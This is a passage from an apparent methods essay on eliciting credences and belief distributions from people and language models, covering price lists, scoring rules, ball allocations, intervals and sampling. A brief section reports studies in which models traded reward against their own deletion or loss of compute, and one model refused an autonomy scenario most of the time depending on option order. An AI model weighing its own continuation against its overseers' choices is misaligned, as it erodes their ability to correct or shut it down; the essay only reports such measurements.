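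If the share of runs in which the model takes the urn doesn't rise with k, the model has no matching probability. Offering "indifferent" as a third answer is risky, even though matching probabilities are defined by indifference. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) includes the reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-8B, that had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. The model considered at length whether to answer "Indifferent" on the grounds that it could not receive money, before choosing $30.

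Tak and colleagues also tested models on a version of Ellsberg's urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball won a prize such as $30, and the researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the options. Most of the models, which came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The exception was a version of Olmo 3 without reasoning, which mostly followed the order of the options and so only looked neutral.

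If a model also prefers known odds when the event is rain, its matching probabilities for rain and for no rain will both be too low. These results can't show by how much, because a model with no information about the mix in the unknown urn should give red the same probability in both urns, so even a slight preference for the known urn decides the choice. Tak and colleagues also had the models always give their most probable answer instead of sampling at random, which turns a slight preference into the same choice every time. A model that chose the known urn in every run could therefore have a matching probability for red from the unknown urn of 0.49, which would cause little error, or one as low as 0.2.

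To find out, an experimenter would remove red balls from the known urn until the model switched. If it switched at 20 red balls in 50, its matching probability would be 0.4, and the same result for black would give b = 0.2. The correction could then recover the credence, but it would fail for a model that preferred any known chance, however small, to any unknown one. Such a model would have matching probabilities near 0 for both rain and no rain, and the formula would return one half for every event.

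The dislike of ambiguity may not extend to rain. Descriptions of how people choose between Ellsberg's urns are presumably common in training text, so a model may be repeating the usual answer. Students who were asked about the stock index showed no such aversion. Measuring b for rain and no rain would show whether a given model has the aversion under a given prompt, but the result might not hold for another prompt. Tak and colleagues shifted Qwen3-4B's choices without changing its information about the urns. It chose the known urn somewhat more often when they told it to act sad, and less often when they induced sadness by changing its internal activations.

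The exchangeability method avoids the problem because neither bet has known odds. The experimenter asks the model to choose between £10 if tomorrow's temperature is below a threshold and £10 if it is not, and finds the threshold at which it picks each bet half the time. A model that sees each question in a fresh context cannot answer one strategically to improve later ones, but an error in the midpoint would still carry over to later questions, so the fixed cuts of Abdellaoui and colleagues remain useful. The greater danger is that a model will follow the order of the options, as the Olmo version did. With the order shuffled, such a model would pick each bet half the time at every threshold, and a researcher who tried only 12°C would mistake that for its midpoint. She should also offer thresholds such as −40°C and 60°C, at each of which any model attending to the weather will choose the same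 bet every time.

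## Multiple price lists for beliefs

Under the matching mechanism, a respondent names a probability and a computer compares it with a random draw. A multiple price list (MPL) puts the same comparisons in a table, so the respondent only has to choose one option in each row. Here is a list for the belief that it will rain tomorrow, with the answers of a respondent whose credence is 0.7.

| Row | Bet | Lottery | Her choice |
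|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 if it rains | £10 with a 5% chance | Bet |
| 2 | £10 if it rains | £10 with a 15% chance | Bet |
| 3 | £10 if it rains | £10 with a 25% chance | Bet |
| 4 | £10 if it rains | £10 with a 35% chance | Bet |
| 5 | £10 if it rains | £10 with a 45% chance | Bet |
| 6 | £10 if it rains | £10 with a 55% chance | Bet |
| 7 | £10 if it rains | £10 with a 65% chance | Bet |
| 8 | £10 if it rains | £10 with a 75% chance | Lottery |
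| 9 | £10 if it rains | £10 with an 85% chance | Lottery |
| 10 | £10 if it rains | £10 with a 95% chance | Lottery |

She switches between rows 7 and 8, so her credence is between 0.65 and 0.75, and an experimenter might record the midpoint. Strictly, the switch locates her matching probability, which is below her credence if she dislikes unknown odds. Someone who takes the bet in every row has a credence above 0.95, but the list can't distinguish 0.96 from 0.999.

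After the participant fills in the table, the experimenter draws one row at random and gives her the option she chose there. The list is the matching mechanism with ten possible draws, so honest choices are best for the same reason, and the incentives are just as flat. Switching one row too early lowers her chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

A second list can narrow the interval, with rows from 66% to 74%. But if the experimenter pays for a row of the second list, a respondent who expects this will claim a very high credence in the first, because the second will then offer her lotteries with very high chances. To prevent this, the experimenter can treat the two lists as one list of 99 rows, from 1% to 99%, and draw the row to pay from all 99. The respondent's answers to the first list determine her choices in most of these rows, and her answers to the second determine the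 rest.

### The same format for risk

The best-known price list in economics measures attitudes to risk rather than beliefs. Charles Holt and Susan Laury introduced it in 2002, and *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) repeated it with 72 people. Each row offers a choice between a safer lottery that pays $21 or $16 and a riskier one that pays $38.50 or $1. The chance of the better prize is the same for both lotteries and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. The average payments are equal when that chance is about 46%, so a risk-neutral person takes the safer lottery in the first four rows and then switches. Every chance is printed on the page, so a person's beliefs play no part, and the row where she switches depends on what the different sums are worth to her.

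In Goeree and García-Pola's experiment, 69.4% of people chose the safer lottery in five or more rows of the price list, which researchers usually interpret as risk aversion. Goeree and García-Pola argue that this interpretation depends on assuming a particular family of utility functions, one that includes the square root. A person who values $16 and $21 almost equally, and very differently from $1 and $38.50, could switch at any row. They therefore gave the same people pairs of lotteries with equal averages, one more spread out than the other. This test assumes no particular function, because a risk-averse person always avoids the more spread-out lottery. Only 29.6% of the answers fit this pattern, and people who had made many safe choices in the price list were no more likely to fit it.

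This objection applies to attempts to correct reports under the quadratic scoring rule for risk aversion, if the researcher estimates risk aversion from lottery choices by assuming a family of utility functions. It doesn't apply to a belief list, which has only one prize, so the shape of the utility function doesn't affect choices. The same is true of the binarized scoring rule.

### Switching twice, or being allowed only one switch

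Some sets of answers are inconsistent with any single credence. Suppose the woman chooses the bet in every row up to 55%, the lottery at 65%, the bet again at 75%, and the lottery in every later row. Her choice at 65% implies a credence below 0.65, but her choice at 75% implies one above 0.75.

Random error can make someone switch more than once even if she understands the task perfectly. Suppose her credence is 0.7 and she judges each row separately, with a bell-shaped error. She will switch more than once on about 3% of lists if the error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and on about 20% if it is 10 points. People who see the whole table at once can make their answers consistent, so they would probably switch back less often for the same amount of error.

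An experimenter can discard such answers, or count the rows in which the respondent took the bet. In the example there are seven, the same as with a single switch between 65% and 75%, so this method gives 0.70. The experimenter can also use a table that accepts only one switch, as Goeree and García-Pola did, departing from Holt and Laury's procedure, but this removes a sign that someone was confused. All 72 people in their experiment gave an orderly list because the table allowed nothing else. In the second task, which asked for the same kind of choice in six versions, only two of the 72 answered the same way every time, as expected utility requires.

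People who don't understand the list may also distort the average. If someone picks a switching point at random, her recorded credence will average 0.5. If one respondent in five does this and the others all have a credence of 0.8, the sample average is 0.74. Some people may instead choose a row near the middle because it looks like a reasonable compromise, which also pulls the average toward 0.5 on a list that runs from 5% to 95%.

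An experimenter can test whether answers are pulled toward the middle of the list by giving two groups lists with different centers. Half of the respondents get the list above, centered at 50%, and the other half get a list from 50% to 95% in five-point steps, centered at 72.5%. Suppose the average answer is 58% on the first list and 62.5% on the second. If people's answers lie a fraction w of the way from their credence to the center of the list, the 4.5-point difference between the averages equals w times the 22.5-point difference between the centers. So w is 0.2 and the average credence is 60%. This calculation assumes that the pull is equally strong on both lists, which a third list with another center could test.

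### A row in a list and the same choice alone

People may choose differently when they see one row of a list by itself. Most of the evidence concerns risk. Experimenters offer a safer and a riskier option as a single choice, then compare the answers with those from a list or with the values people put on each option. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) collected 323 earlier experiments and added 424 from two recent papers that asked the same people both kinds of question. In about 70 to 80% of the experiments, more people took the safer option in the single choice than their lists or stated values implied.

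Single choices and price lists can give different results simply because they may produce different amounts of random error. Many researchers have taken such differences to mean that people have no stable preferences or that one of the methods is biased, but O'Donoghue and colleagues show that neither conclusion follows. Their argument also works for beliefs. Suppose a woman's credence in rain is 0.7 whichever method the experimenter uses, but her judgment varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in single choices and 5 in a list. If she can bet on rain or take a lottery with a 65% chance of the same prize, she bets on rain 69% of the time in a single choice and 84% of the time in a list.

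If the errors are symmetric around zero, both of her percentages must be on the same side of one half. This restriction is much weaker for a group. Suppose half the people take the bet 55% of the time in single choices and 95% of the time in a list, and the other half take it 5% and 45% of the time. Each person stays on the same side of one half, but the group's average is 30% in single choices and 70% in the list.

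O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which pairs of group averages are possible when preferences are stable. Under their strictest assumptions about error, 45% of the earlier experiments and 23% of the others fell outside the possible range. Only 20% and 12% fell outside it by more than sampling error could explain. Most of the gaps are therefore consistent with stable preferences.

But this test can miss real differences. When the same people had answered both kinds of question, O'Donoghue and colleagues compared each person's choices with their stated values, assuming that errors and preferences were normally distributed. This stronger test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Contrary to the usual account, single choices made people look more cautious in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. People looked more cautious when they chose between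 a sure sum and a lottery with two outcomes, and less cautious when the lottery had three. There was no systematic difference when both options were two-outcome lotteries.

The two-outcome lotteries most closely match a belief list, in which neither option is certain. This is mildly reassuring, but the risk experiments gave people known probabilities, which a bet on rain lacks. The analysis also assumes that errors average zero. If people are drawn toward the middle of the list, that assumption fails, and the test could reject stable preferences because of the list's layout.

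### Fitting a switch point

A language model can answer the same row many times in fresh contexts, so an experimenter gets a percentage for each row. To turn these percentages into one switch point, she can fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

P(lottery at chance k) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bk)).

Here b sets how steeply the curve rises, and a shifts it left or right. The curve equals one half when a + bk = 0, so the switch point is k = −a/b.

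In the example from the last section, a model chose the urn in 10%, 40% and 80% of runs when the urn's chance of winning was 55%, 60% and 65%. The log odds of these rates are −2.20, −0.41 and 1.39. They rise by 1.79 for every five points, so b is 0.358 and the curve passes one half at 61.1%. With 20 runs per row, the switch point has a standard error of about 0.8 points. This includes only chance variation between runs, and a different wording might move the switch point much further.

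The formula gives a switch point even when the answers contain no switch. When the order is balanced, a model that chooses by the order of the options takes the lottery in about half of the runs in every row. The slope b is close to zero, so −a/b can take any value. If the lottery's share rose from 48% in the 5% row to 52% in the 95% row, the formula would give a switch point of 50%, which looks like a plausible credence. If the share rose from 58% to 62% instead, the formula would give about −175%. The experimenter should therefore check that b is clearly positive before reading the switch point, and report no credence if it isn't.

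The point where the curve crosses one half, −a/b, is also not a credence if the curve slopes the wrong way, with the model taking a 5% lottery more often than a 95% one. The formula still gives a number in that case. A sharp reversal may mean that the model, or the software that records its answers, has mixed up the labels, which swapping them would reveal. A gentle reversal suggests that the model is responding to something other than the chance of winning.

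Rows with chances of 0% and 100% serve the same purpose as the extreme temperatures in the last section. Without them, an experimenter might think that a model that always chose the bet was almost certain of rain.

### Lists given to language models

The studies that have used such lists on models measured preferences rather than beliefs. In *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion or a loss of computing power, rated from 0 to 10 in severity. In the sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The researchers asked for 50 answers at each of the 11 levels and fitted a logistic curve for each of the 48 combinations of model and scenario.

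The choices changed significantly with the level in 23 combinations. The researchers say that the switch point lay within the tested range in 15, though their table shows 16. They gave no switch point for 17 combinations because the answers did not vary, so they could not fit a curve. In the other eight, the slope was not distinguishable from zero, and the formula gave switch points from −51 to 69 on a scale of 0 to 10.

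Some curves with a clear slope also had no usable switch point. For GPT-4o and free time, the switch point was −3.46, and the fitted curve implies that the model gave up the top score about 90% of the time even when the prompt offered no free time at all. The mention of free time seems to have mattered more than the amount. The equivalent in a belief list would be a model that takes a bet because the prompt mentions rain. Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent trade-offs in only five of the 48 combinations when they applied stricter criteria that also covered the size and smoothness of the change.

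Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, used a design closer to a price list. In a typical task, a model chose between a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens (imaginary units of reward) and a sure amount that varied by row. They asked each row as a separate question, so that the model couldn't use the range of the list as a guide, and put each option first equally often. They then fitted a logistic curve to the choices, with a small penalty on steep slopes. Without the penalty, a model that switched from always choosing the gamble to always choosing the sure amount would have no best-fitting curve, because a steeper one would always fit slightly better.

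The comparison of models across scenarios excluded a curve if its switch point was at the end of the range, if the model made an obviously wrong choice in an extreme row, or if its answers ran backward between neighboring rows by more than chance would explain. The last rule is lenient. With 50 answers per row, a curve can pass it even if the share choosing the sure amount falls from 60% to 40% as the amount rises from one row to the next. Among seven pairs of older and newer models, 16 of the older models' curves failed these checks, compared with six of the newer models' curves.

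The spacing of the rows limits a price list's precision. GPT-5.6 Sol's switch point was 9.50 tokens, with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98. The rows were one token apart, and the model took the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but took a sure 10 tokens over the gamble. The gamble was worth 10 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral model could also have a switch point of 9.50. More runs would not have narrowed the interval, because the model always switched in the same gap. Similarly, a model that always switches between 65% and 75% on a belief list could have any credence in between.

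The risk benchmark suggests that recent models can give orderly answers to a list, but it doesn't show that the point where they switch on a belief list would be their credence. The prompt stated the 50% chance, so a model could calculate which option was worth more. On a belief list, the model has to supply one of the two chances itself. Answers were less stable in the benchmark scenarios that left more to the model's judgment. In three cases where the prompt didn't say how much a bad outcome mattered, changes to the prompt moved the switch point by 15 to 24% of the range. In three matched cases that stated a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing, they moved it by 1 to 6%.

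A change in the switch point can also mean different things on the two kinds of list. Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 tokens when the reward was its own and at 7.8 when choosing for a person, which could be sensible caution with someone else's reward. On a belief list, the chance of rain doesn't depend on who gets the £10, so a similar shift would mean the list was measuring something other than the model's credence.

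*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) measured how much a model's preference for earlier or later options changed between prompts that favored the future and prompts that favored the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later options when prompted to think about the future. An assistant may have good reason to adopt its user's patience. But an instruction to be optimistic shouldn't change the probability of rain that a model reports, and the same comparison on a belief list would measure how much it does.

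### One prompt or one per row

In the risk benchmark, Mikaelson and colleagues also put all 11 sure amounts in a single prompt and compared the switch points with those from separate prompts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, it made no difference. For Claude Opus 5, the two methods differed by 1.46 tokens, about 7% of the gamble's range. A shift of the same size on a belief list would be about seven percentage points. Putting the gamble or the sure amount first moved Opus 5's switch point by 0.95 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but on its measure larger numbers mean less stability.)

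Earlier OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the rows together or wrote out their reasoning. The researchers suggest that both conditions made the gamble's average value easier to calculate. On a belief list, a model that sees every row can decide that rain is 70% likely and fill in the table to match. The list then adds little to asking the model for a probability. A clean switch would show that the model can compare numbers, but not that it would act on its stated probability if offered a single bet.

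With ten rows, two orders and 20 runs of each, separate prompts take 400 calls, whereas 20 runs of the full list take 20. The extra calls show whether the model's choices respond to the chance at all. They also reveal missing answers, which a researcher should count separately for each order. In one scenario, about its own autonomy, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

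When separate prompts produce a gradual curve, the model may be reaching a different credence each time it reasons about the weather, or it may have a steady credence and choose inconsistently. To tell these apart, an experimenter can adapt Smolin and Wilder's design by asking every row as a separate continuation of one piece of reasoning, then repeating this with new reasoning. If the answers switch cleanly within each piece of reasoning, but at a different row from one piece to the next, the credence varies between runs, and the spread of the switch points measures how much. If they don't switch cleanly, the noise comes from the choices themselves.

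## Eliciting whole distributions with bins and balls

A price list elicits one probability for one event, but many decisions depend on more of the distribution. Suppose two gardeners both think there is a 50% chance that the temperature will be at least 12°C at noon tomorrow. One expects between 10 and 14°C, and the other thinks anything from −2 to 26°C is possible. Only the second has a reason to protect her seedlings from frost, but both would give the same answer if asked about 12°C.

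### From balls to a distribution

The experimenter chooses a range that covers every outcome the respondent considers plausible, divides it into bins, and gives her 10 or 20 balls. She puts more balls in the bins she thinks more likely. With 20 balls, each one represents a probability of 5%. The woman who was indifferent between bets on either side of 12°C might place them like this.

| Noon temperature | Balls | Probability |
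|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6°C | 1 | 5% |
| 6 to 9°C | 4 | 20% |
| 9 to 12°C | 5 | 25% |
| 12 to 15°C | 7 | 35% |
| 15 to 18°C | 2 | 10% |
| 18 to 21°C | 1 | 5% |

To estimate her mean, the experimenter treats each ball as if it lay in the middle of its bin:

(1 × 4.5 + 4 × 7.5 + 5 × 10.5 + 7 × 13.5 + 2 × 16.5 + 1 × 19.5)/20 = 11.7°C.

The standard deviation, calculated the same way, is 3.6°C. Removing one ball from each end leaves 18 balls, so she gives a 90% probability to the range from 6 to 18°C. A 95% interval would leave out half a ball at each end. An analyst can cut the end bins in half and report 4.5 to 19.5°C, but this assumes she considers all temperatures within a bin equally likely, which she has not said.

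The number of balls limits her precision. If her credence in a bin is 12%, she has to choose between 10% and 15% with 20 balls, or between 10% and 20% with 10. Rounding to the nearest ball shifts a bin's probability by at most 2.5 percentage points with 20 balls and 5 points with 10, but the error can be larger because the balls also have to add up to the fixed total. Someone who thinks all six bins are equally likely wants 16.7% in each. With 10 balls, the closest she can get is two balls in four of the bins and one in each of the others, which leaves those two bins 6.7 points too low.

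Rounding distorts the mean less, since moving one of 20 balls to the next bin changes it by only 0.15°C. Rounding distorts small probabilities the most. A 2% chance of frost corresponds to less than half a ball, so she will usually leave that bin empty, and an analyst who takes the allocation literally will conclude that she thinks frost is impossible.

### Paying for a whole distribution

Matheson and Winkler extended the quadratic scoring rule to many bins in 1976. If r₁ to r_K are the shares of balls in the K bins and the outcome falls in bin k, the score is

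S = 2r_k − (r₁² + r₂² + … + r_K²).

The first term rewards balls in the right bin, and the second penalizes piling them up anywhere. With two bins, this is the ordinary QSR on a different scale. A respondent with credences p₁ to p_K expects a score of

Σpᵢ² − Σ(rᵢ − pᵢ)².

Only the second sum contains her report, and it is zero when every share equals her credence. A risk-neutral respondent with no other stake in the outcome therefore does best by reporting honestly. If she must use whole balls, she does best with the allocation whose shares have the smallest squared distance from her credences.

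Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, used ten bins and paid $25 plus $25 times the quadratic score. A participant who put all her tokens in one bin earned $50 or nothing, and one who spread them evenly earned $27.50 whatever the outcome. Under this rule, tokens in a bin next to the correct one earn no more than tokens in a distant bin.

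Risk aversion flattens a reported distribution, but usually not by much. Suppose the woman in the table has square-root utility and faces the same payments in pounds. If she reports honestly, she earns between £21.50 and £36.50, depending on which of her six bins contains the temperature. She would prefer to lower her tallest bin from 35% to about 32% and raise each end bin from 5% to about 6%. These changes are smaller than one ball, which represents 5%, and her best allocation of 20 whole balls is still the honest one. Harrison and colleagues say the effect is virtually imperceptible at the levels of risk aversion that experimenters usually find. According to de Haan's *Eliciting belief distributions using a random two-level partitioning of the state space* (2020), the same four economists concluded in a 2017 article that reported distributions need only a limited correction for risk aversion.

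If risk aversion hardly matters, paying in chances of a prize should produce the same reports as paying in money. Harrison and colleagues tested this with 126 students in Atlanta. The students watched a cage of 100 red and white balls spin ten times, then spread 100 tokens over ten ranges for the percentage of red balls. The average reports under the two payments differed by 2.07 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In one session with 11 red balls, the students paid in money gave an average of 25%, which fell to 16% when three students who seemed confused were excluded.

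This supports using the method to find people's average estimates, but it is a weak test of flattening because the statistical tests compared averages, not spreads. A risk-averse person with a symmetric distribution would report the right average even if she spread her tokens too widely.

The flat-payoff problem gets worse as the bins get narrower. De Haan proves that the penalty for reporting any given false distribution under the QSR shrinks towards zero as the number of bins grows. In one of his examples, the respondent's score is her chance of winning a prize, and her belief is a bell curve centered on 100 with a standard deviation of 15, on a range from 0 to 200. If she centers her report on 115 instead, his formula implies that her chance of winning falls by about 4 percentage points with bins 10 units wide, 0.4 points with bins 1 unit wide and 0.04 points with bins 0.1 units wide.

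De Haan's alternative is to wait until the respondent has reported, then cut the range at random into a few large pieces and cut each of those into smaller ones. The experimenter finds the large piece that contains the outcome and pays the prize if the outcome lies in the small piece within it that the respondent's report made most likely. No other report gives her a better chance of the prize than an honest one. In simulations, the incentive stayed about as strong when the bins became narrow, but he didn't test the procedure on people.

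### Surveys and expert interviews

Survey researchers use balls because the format is easy to answer, and they mostly don't pay for accuracy. *Eliciting subjective probabilities in internet surveys* (Delavande and Rohwedder, 2008) asked Americans aged 51 and over about their future Social Security benefits. One randomly chosen group placed 20 balls in seven bins, and the other answered questions about percentage chances. Nearly everyone in the first group gave a usable answer, while about 20% of the answers in the second were too inconsistent to use. The two formats otherwise performed similarly.

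Part of this advantage comes from the format itself. Twenty balls always add up to 100%, so even a confused respondent gives a usable answer, whether or not it reflects what she thinks. Similarly, a price list that allows only one switch always produces consistent answers. Keeping everyone in the sample still helps, because dropping a fifth of them can bias the results if the people who contradict themselves also have different expectations from the rest.

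Analysts who interview experts call a similar procedure the roulette method, because the expert places chips on a grid. The analyst fits a smooth curve to the columns of chips and shows it to the expert, who can move chips if the curve looks wrong. SHELF, a set of tools for such interviews, includes the method. But Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, estimate that only a tiny fraction of the people who build statistical models use tools like SHELF. They partly blame the difficulty of showing that the tools help, which requires recruiting senior experts to work through complex tasks with unfamiliar software.

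### How the bins change the answer

The respondent may treat the bins themselves as a hint. If she is unsure, she may start by spreading the balls evenly across them and then adjust too little. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence, a bias toward the "ignorance prior", which gives every bin the same probability.

Suppose a man believes there is a 50% chance that the temperature is at least 12°C. One form has three bins below 12°C and one above, so spreading the balls evenly would put 25% of them above. Another has one bin below and three above, so an even spread would put 75% above. If both his answers lie a fifth of the way from his credence to the even spread, he reports 45% on the first form and 55% on the second. An experimenter can use this gap to estimate the pull toward an even spread and remove it, as with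 two price lists that have different centers.

*Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations with Visual Aids in Developing Countries* reports an experiment in India in which people allocated beans to intervals. The experiment varied the number of beans, the order of the questions, and whether the range was set in advance or based on the respondent's own answers. The results were very robust to all three changes. People may rely more on the layout when they know less about the subject, so a researcher asking about something unfamiliar should still try more than one set of bins.

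### Asking for quantiles and intervals

The experimenter can avoid bins by fixing the probabilities and asking for the values. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the woman's 50% quantile, or median, is 12°C. In *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, Eyting and Schmidt (2019) ask respondents for several point predictions. They show that payments linear in the size of the error partly reveal a respondent's distribution, without bins that could anchor her answers.

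An experimenter can also pay for an interval, which is a pair of quantiles. To elicit a 90% interval, he deducts 1p for every degree of its width and 20p for every degree by which the temperature falls outside it. If a risk-neutral respondent raises the top slightly, the extra width costs her money whatever happens, but she saves 20 times as much if the temperature turns out to be higher. Raising it is worthwhile as long as she thinks the chance of that is more than 1 in 20, so she stops when 5% of her probability lies above the interval. By the same reasoning, she leaves 5% below it. For the woman with 20 balls, the best interval is 6 to 18°C.

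### Stated intervals from language models

An experimenter can get a distribution from a language model by having it allocate balls to bins or state quantiles, by reading the probabilities it assigns to digits, or by asking for a single value many times and counting how often each answer appears. Stated intervals are the easiest to check against the facts.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to stand in for experts. The 400 questions covered personality traits, health and jobs, and each asked for an estimate and a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with 42.6% for Claude Opus and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku. Giving models more time to reason widened their intervals but did not significantly change the share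 that contained the true value.

The intervals were narrow, and many were also centered on the wrong values. On questions about the share of Americans with some health characteristic, the median answer was 18.0% and the median truth was 40.3%. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. One question asks what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without saying where extremely high begins. It also asks for a "confidence interval", which in a survey report usually means the error from interviewing only a sample. A model that copied that usage would give a narrow interval however unsure it was.

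Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to decide how wide an interval should be. They set aside 30% of the answers and, for each one, divided the error by the width of the model's interval. They chose a number q at least as large as about 95% of these ratios, and replaced each remaining interval with the model's estimate plus or minus q times the interval's original width. Coverage rose close to 95% in most cases.

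The value of q was typically between 2 and 5. The paper describes this as widening the intervals two to five times, but its formula adds q widths on each side of the model's answer, which makes them four to ten times as wide. For example, if a model answers 12°C with an interval of 10 to 14°C, the interval becomes 4 to 20°C when q is 2. The calibration sets were also small. With 30 answers, the formula sets q equal to the largest ratio, so one large error determines the width of every interval. With fewer than 19, it gives no finite q, although the paper recommends a minimum of 15.

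A corrected interval can help someone make a decision, but it is not the model's belief. The truth serum of Offerman and colleagues recovers what the respondent thinks by removing a distortion caused by the payment. Conformal prediction adjusts the interval using the true answers, so the result reflects how wrong the model tends to be. If a model is sure of a wrong answer, that is still its belief, and the correction replaces it with a better estimate.

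Asking for more of the distribution doesn't solve the accuracy problem. *OpenEstimate* (2025) asked leading models for whole distributions for 178 real-world statistics. The models' distributions were often no more accurate than estimates from a handful of observations, though starting from them and adding data usually gave better results than starting from no information.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

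Asking a model for tomorrow's noon temperature 200 times and plotting the answers usually won't show its belief distribution if the model was trained to follow instructions, because the answers aren't draws from that belief. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show the problem in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

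The researchers measured error by total variation distance, the share of balls that must move to turn one allocation into another. Across five target distributions, sampling had an average error of 0.52, and seven rewordings of the prompt mostly lowered it only to between 0.43 and 0.50. For a target of 70% A, one rewording had the model think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. Every number it wrote lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. The error was 0.03 when the researchers asked for a list of 20 examples, which is much like placing 20 balls, or for the probabilities themselves.

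Success on these targets means little, because the prompt stated the probabilities and the model only had to repeat them. A better test used 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys, for which the model had to supply the distribution itself. GPT-4o's average error against the real results was 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people and 0.22 when it was asked once for the distribution of answers. It may have read some of those results in training, which would help it describe a published survey but not predict tomorrow's temperature.

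Training models to follow instructions makes sampling worse. Jang and colleagues compared three small instruction-tuned models with their untuned versions. The average error rose from about 0.2 for each untuned version to 0.34 for Llama, 0.45 for Mistral and 0.54 for Qwen. Further training the Qwen model on text without instructions did not raise its error.

Reading the probabilities a model gives to digits avoids repeated sampling. In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) multiply the probabilities of the tokens that spell out a number. If a model gives "1" a probability of 0.8 as the first digit, "2" a probability of 0.25 after it, and an end marker a probability of 0.95 after that, then 12 has a probability of 0.19. The end marker distinguishes 12 from 120. Decimal notation determines the bins, and writing numbers to more decimal places makes them narrower.

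The distributions they read from the digit probabilities closely matched the ones they got by sampling, as expected, because sampling at a temperature of 1 draws from the same probabilities. Reading the probabilities therefore cannot help when a model's samples collapse onto one answer. In Jang and colleagues' 70/30 test, GPT-4o's probabilities favored its preferred answer by more than two million to one.

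### When the routes disagree

Samples and digit probabilities are the weakest evidence of a model's belief about a quantity. A model that answers 12°C in all 200 runs may be giving its best guess, like the forecaster who has to answer yes or no, so the lack of spread doesn't show that it is certain. If its answers vary, the variation may come from its reasoning or the wording of the prompt, as well as from uncertainty about the weather.

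Ball allocations and stated quantiles both measure uncertainty directly. When they conflict, accuracy can't settle which one is the model's belief, since beliefs can be wrong. A better criterion, which Smolin and Wilder used for single probabilities, is whether the reported number predicts the model's other outputs. Suppose a model places 20 balls as in the table and, in a fresh context, states a 95% interval from 10 to 14°C. Its ball allocation gives that range a probability of about 40%. The experimenter can then offer the model a choice between a bet that pays £10 if the temperature falls between 10 and 14°C and a lottery with a 65% chance of £10. The model should take the lottery if it acts on its ball allocation and the bet if it acts on its interval.

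The ball allocation is the better first estimate of the model's beliefs, because it covers every range the experimenter might offer bets on and can be tested by redrawing the bins. The experimenter might move the boundaries by a degree, or split the bin from 12 to 15°C into three, and check that the total for that range stays near 35%. If the total changes with the bins, the model is responding to how the bins are drawn, and its choices between bets are a better guide to what it believes.

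## What these methods assume about the respondent

When a model's ball allocation and its stated interval disagree, its choices between bets can show which one it acts on. This works only if the model treats a bet the way the theory supposes. The methods described so far rest on six assumptions:

1. The respondent has a credence in the event before the question comes, and rewording the question doesn't change it.
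2. She wants the prize and expects to get it if she wins.
3. She always prefers a better chance of the prize to a worse one.
4. She treats each task as if it were the only one.
5. The prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event occurs.
6. Someone will check whether the event occurred.

Every method needs a credence to report, and every paid method needs a respondent who wants the payment. They differ on the other four.

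| Method | Prefers a better chance | Treats each task alone | Prize worth the same either way | Event checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid question | No | No | No | No |
| Quadratic scoring rule | Yes | Only if other tasks pay | Yes | Yes |
| Binarized scoring rule | Yes | Only if other tasks pay | Yes | Yes |
| Matching probability, price list | Yes | Yes, across rows | Yes | Yes |
| Exchangeable events | Yes | Yes, across questions | Yes | Yes |
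| Bayesian truth serum | Yes | Only if other tasks pay | No | No |

Some methods make assumptions that the table doesn't show. The QSR assumes a risk-neutral respondent, the BSR assumes one who treats her degrees of belief like known odds, and a matching probability equals her credence only if she doesn't mind unknown odds. The Bayesian truth serum, explained below, doesn't need a checkable event because it pays each person according to other people's answers. An unpaid question avoids almost all the assumptions the other methods make, but it relies on the respondent being honest without an incentive.

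### A credence that survives rewording

People do not clearly meet this assumption either. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) describes an imaginary speaker whose audience objects to every word the speaker proposes for a model's beliefs. The speaker replies that the beliefs researchers get from people depend on the elicitation method, and that people's reported beliefs don't always explain their decisions.

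A model cannot have a credence about rain in a particular town before it reads the weather report in the prompt. For a model, then, the assumption has to mean that the report determines the credence and the wording of the question does not. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that this holds. They note that models can assign different probabilities to "yes" depending on whether the question is "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" or "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?"

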